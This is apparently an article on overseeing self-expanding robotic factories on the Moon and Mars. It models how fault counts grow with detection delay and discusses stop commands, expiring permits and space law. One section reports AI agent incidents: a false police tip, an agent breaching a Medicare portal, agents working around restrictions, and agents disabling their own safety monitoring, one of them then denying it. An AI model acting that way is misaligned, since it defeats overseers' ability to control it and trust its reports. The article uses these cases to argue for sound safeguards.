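|---|---|
| 45 minutes, about the longest round trip to Mars | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 day | 4 |
| 60 days | 260 |
| 180 days | 1,000 |
| 360 days | 3,000 |

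If people take 60 days to notice a fault, moving the factory from the Moon to Mars adds less than one faulty machine. An inspection that finds the fault in a day would prevent more than 250 faulty machines.

The equation also gives the longest permissible delay for a chosen number of faulty machines:

L = D · log₂(1 + F/N)

To keep the number of faulty machines below 50, people must stop a factory of 1,000 machines within 12.7 days. With 10,000 machines they have 31 hours, and with a million they have 19 minutes, which is less than a signal's round trip to Mars much of the time. So a delay that hardly matters for a small factory can rule out timely control of a very large one. If the aim is instead to keep the share of faulty machines below 5 per cent, people have about 13 days regardless of the factory's size.

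A fault can also start in one machine that passes it on to the machines it builds. Faulty machines then remain about 1 in 1,000 of the total as the factory grows, so they are easy to miss. If people inspect 50 machines chosen at random, they have only a 5 per cent chance of including a faulty one. After ten doublings, about 1,000 machines would be faulty.

Some faults don't spread, because a machine that breaks down at once builds nothing and attracts attention. Engineers can also verify that each copy of a design file exactly matches the original, which catches copying errors but not mistakes in the original. Metzger and colleagues would retire most machines at the end of each generation, giving people a natural point to check the next design before production starts.

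### How long people take to notice

A recent incident on Earth gives some idea of how long it can take to detect an AI agent's mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). In two months, a signal could make the longest round trip to Mars more than 1,900 times.

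In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The case shows that a government can remain uninformed for months after an incident, whether or not the operator knows about it, but we can't tell from these dates when OpenAI noticed.

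Instructions alone may also fail to restrain a capable agent. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, one of which then falsely denied it.

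At any distance from Earth, if a mine's software writes the only record of its work, people could miss a fault for as long as the record looks normal. It would be safer to check the record against readings from instruments that the software can't alter, such as a separate camera or power meter. Limits on force or output would also be safer in separate hardware than in an instruction to the program that plans the work.

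But the incidents are weak evidence of how often mining robots would fail. These agents had general-purpose tools and internet access, while an excavator has a few motors and a narrow job. Much of today's flight software can only choose among responses that engineers wrote, so it could not invent a way around a limit. A mining company would also probably have staff watching a small number of expensive machines. However, an asteroid mine would have no neighbors to report a failure, whereas outsiders affected by an agent on the internet can complain.

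### Article VI and continuing supervision

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article does not define supervision or require anyone to steer a machine. In practice, states license satellites and leave companies to operate them, often with long gaps in radio contact.

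Supervision can therefore reasonably mean approved limits, logs and a stop command. But "continuing" supervision requires a government to do more than approve a licence application before launch. It also needs to learn what the machines are doing and be able to change or end the activity before any damage becomes serious.

By this standard, Autonomy-1's data would help the US government supervise AstroForge. But if the craft could not respond to a stop command, a government order to AstroForge would have no effect on it. That may be tolerable for one small satellite, but it seems hard to reconcile with Article VI for a factory that can grow.

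A stop command can let metal harden inside a furnace or shut down an oxygen plant that a crew depends on, so engineers would have to choose a safe way to shut down each process. The command must also reach every machine. If one machine that can reproduce by itself does not receive it, ten doublings would take the factory back to about 1,000 machines in less than five years. Metzger and colleagues' design would make this less likely, because it spreads production over specialised sites and no single robot could rebuild the rest.

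With expiring permits, operators would not have to reach every machine to stop it. Each machine would stop building after a set time unless it received a renewal from Earth, much as a probe's command-loss timer triggers a response when no command arrives. The permit's length limits the damage while the machines are out of contact. On Mars, a 12-day permit would expire during the two-week break at solar conjunction. A 14-day permit might barely last, but it would allow 55 faulty machines in the example above instead of 50. Pausing production for two days would usually do little harm, unless people depended on the output.

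### Liability and licences

The 1972 Liability Convention makes the launching state pay for damage that its space objects cause on Earth, even if nobody was at fault. For damage in space, the state pays only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. The convention does not define fault.

If an autonomous mining craft hit another country's satellite, no operator would have chosen the craft's course, so that country would have to look for fault in earlier decisions, such as testing the craft poorly or giving it no way to receive collision warnings. Designing a craft that cannot take a stop command might count against the launching state, since people gave up a chance to prevent the accident. Most of the evidence would be in the craft's own logs, which the launching side would control.

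The Liability Convention covers "space objects" and assigns liability to the states that launch them. It is unclear whether a robot that a self-expanding factory builds on the Moon from lunar metal is a space object, because nobody launched it. A state would still be responsible for its companies' activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but a victim might not be able to claim compensation through the convention's procedure. Governments could settle this by agreeing to treat such machines as parts of the factory that built them.

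A 2015 American law lets companies own what they mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws, as Li and colleagues note. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and reviews payloads, the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio use, and another agency licenses cameras that photograph Earth, but none of them has clear authority over digging on an asteroid. In 2016, the aviation agency approved a lunar lander that the company Moon Express planned but never flew, relying partly on information the company had volunteered.

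In 2023 a House committee approved a bill to make the Commerce Department responsible for certifying new kinds of space activity. The Biden administration wanted to divide the work between Commerce and Transportation. Neither proposal became law before that Congress ended. In August 2025 President Trump's order *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry* required the commerce secretary to propose a process for authorising missions that Article VI covers but existing rules do not clearly address.

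These proposals deal mainly with which agency decides and how quickly, and less with what a regulator should be able to do after launch. For a single spacecraft, a working stop command and prompt fault reports might be enough. A licence for a self-expanding factory should also limit how many machines the factory may build before someone inspects them.
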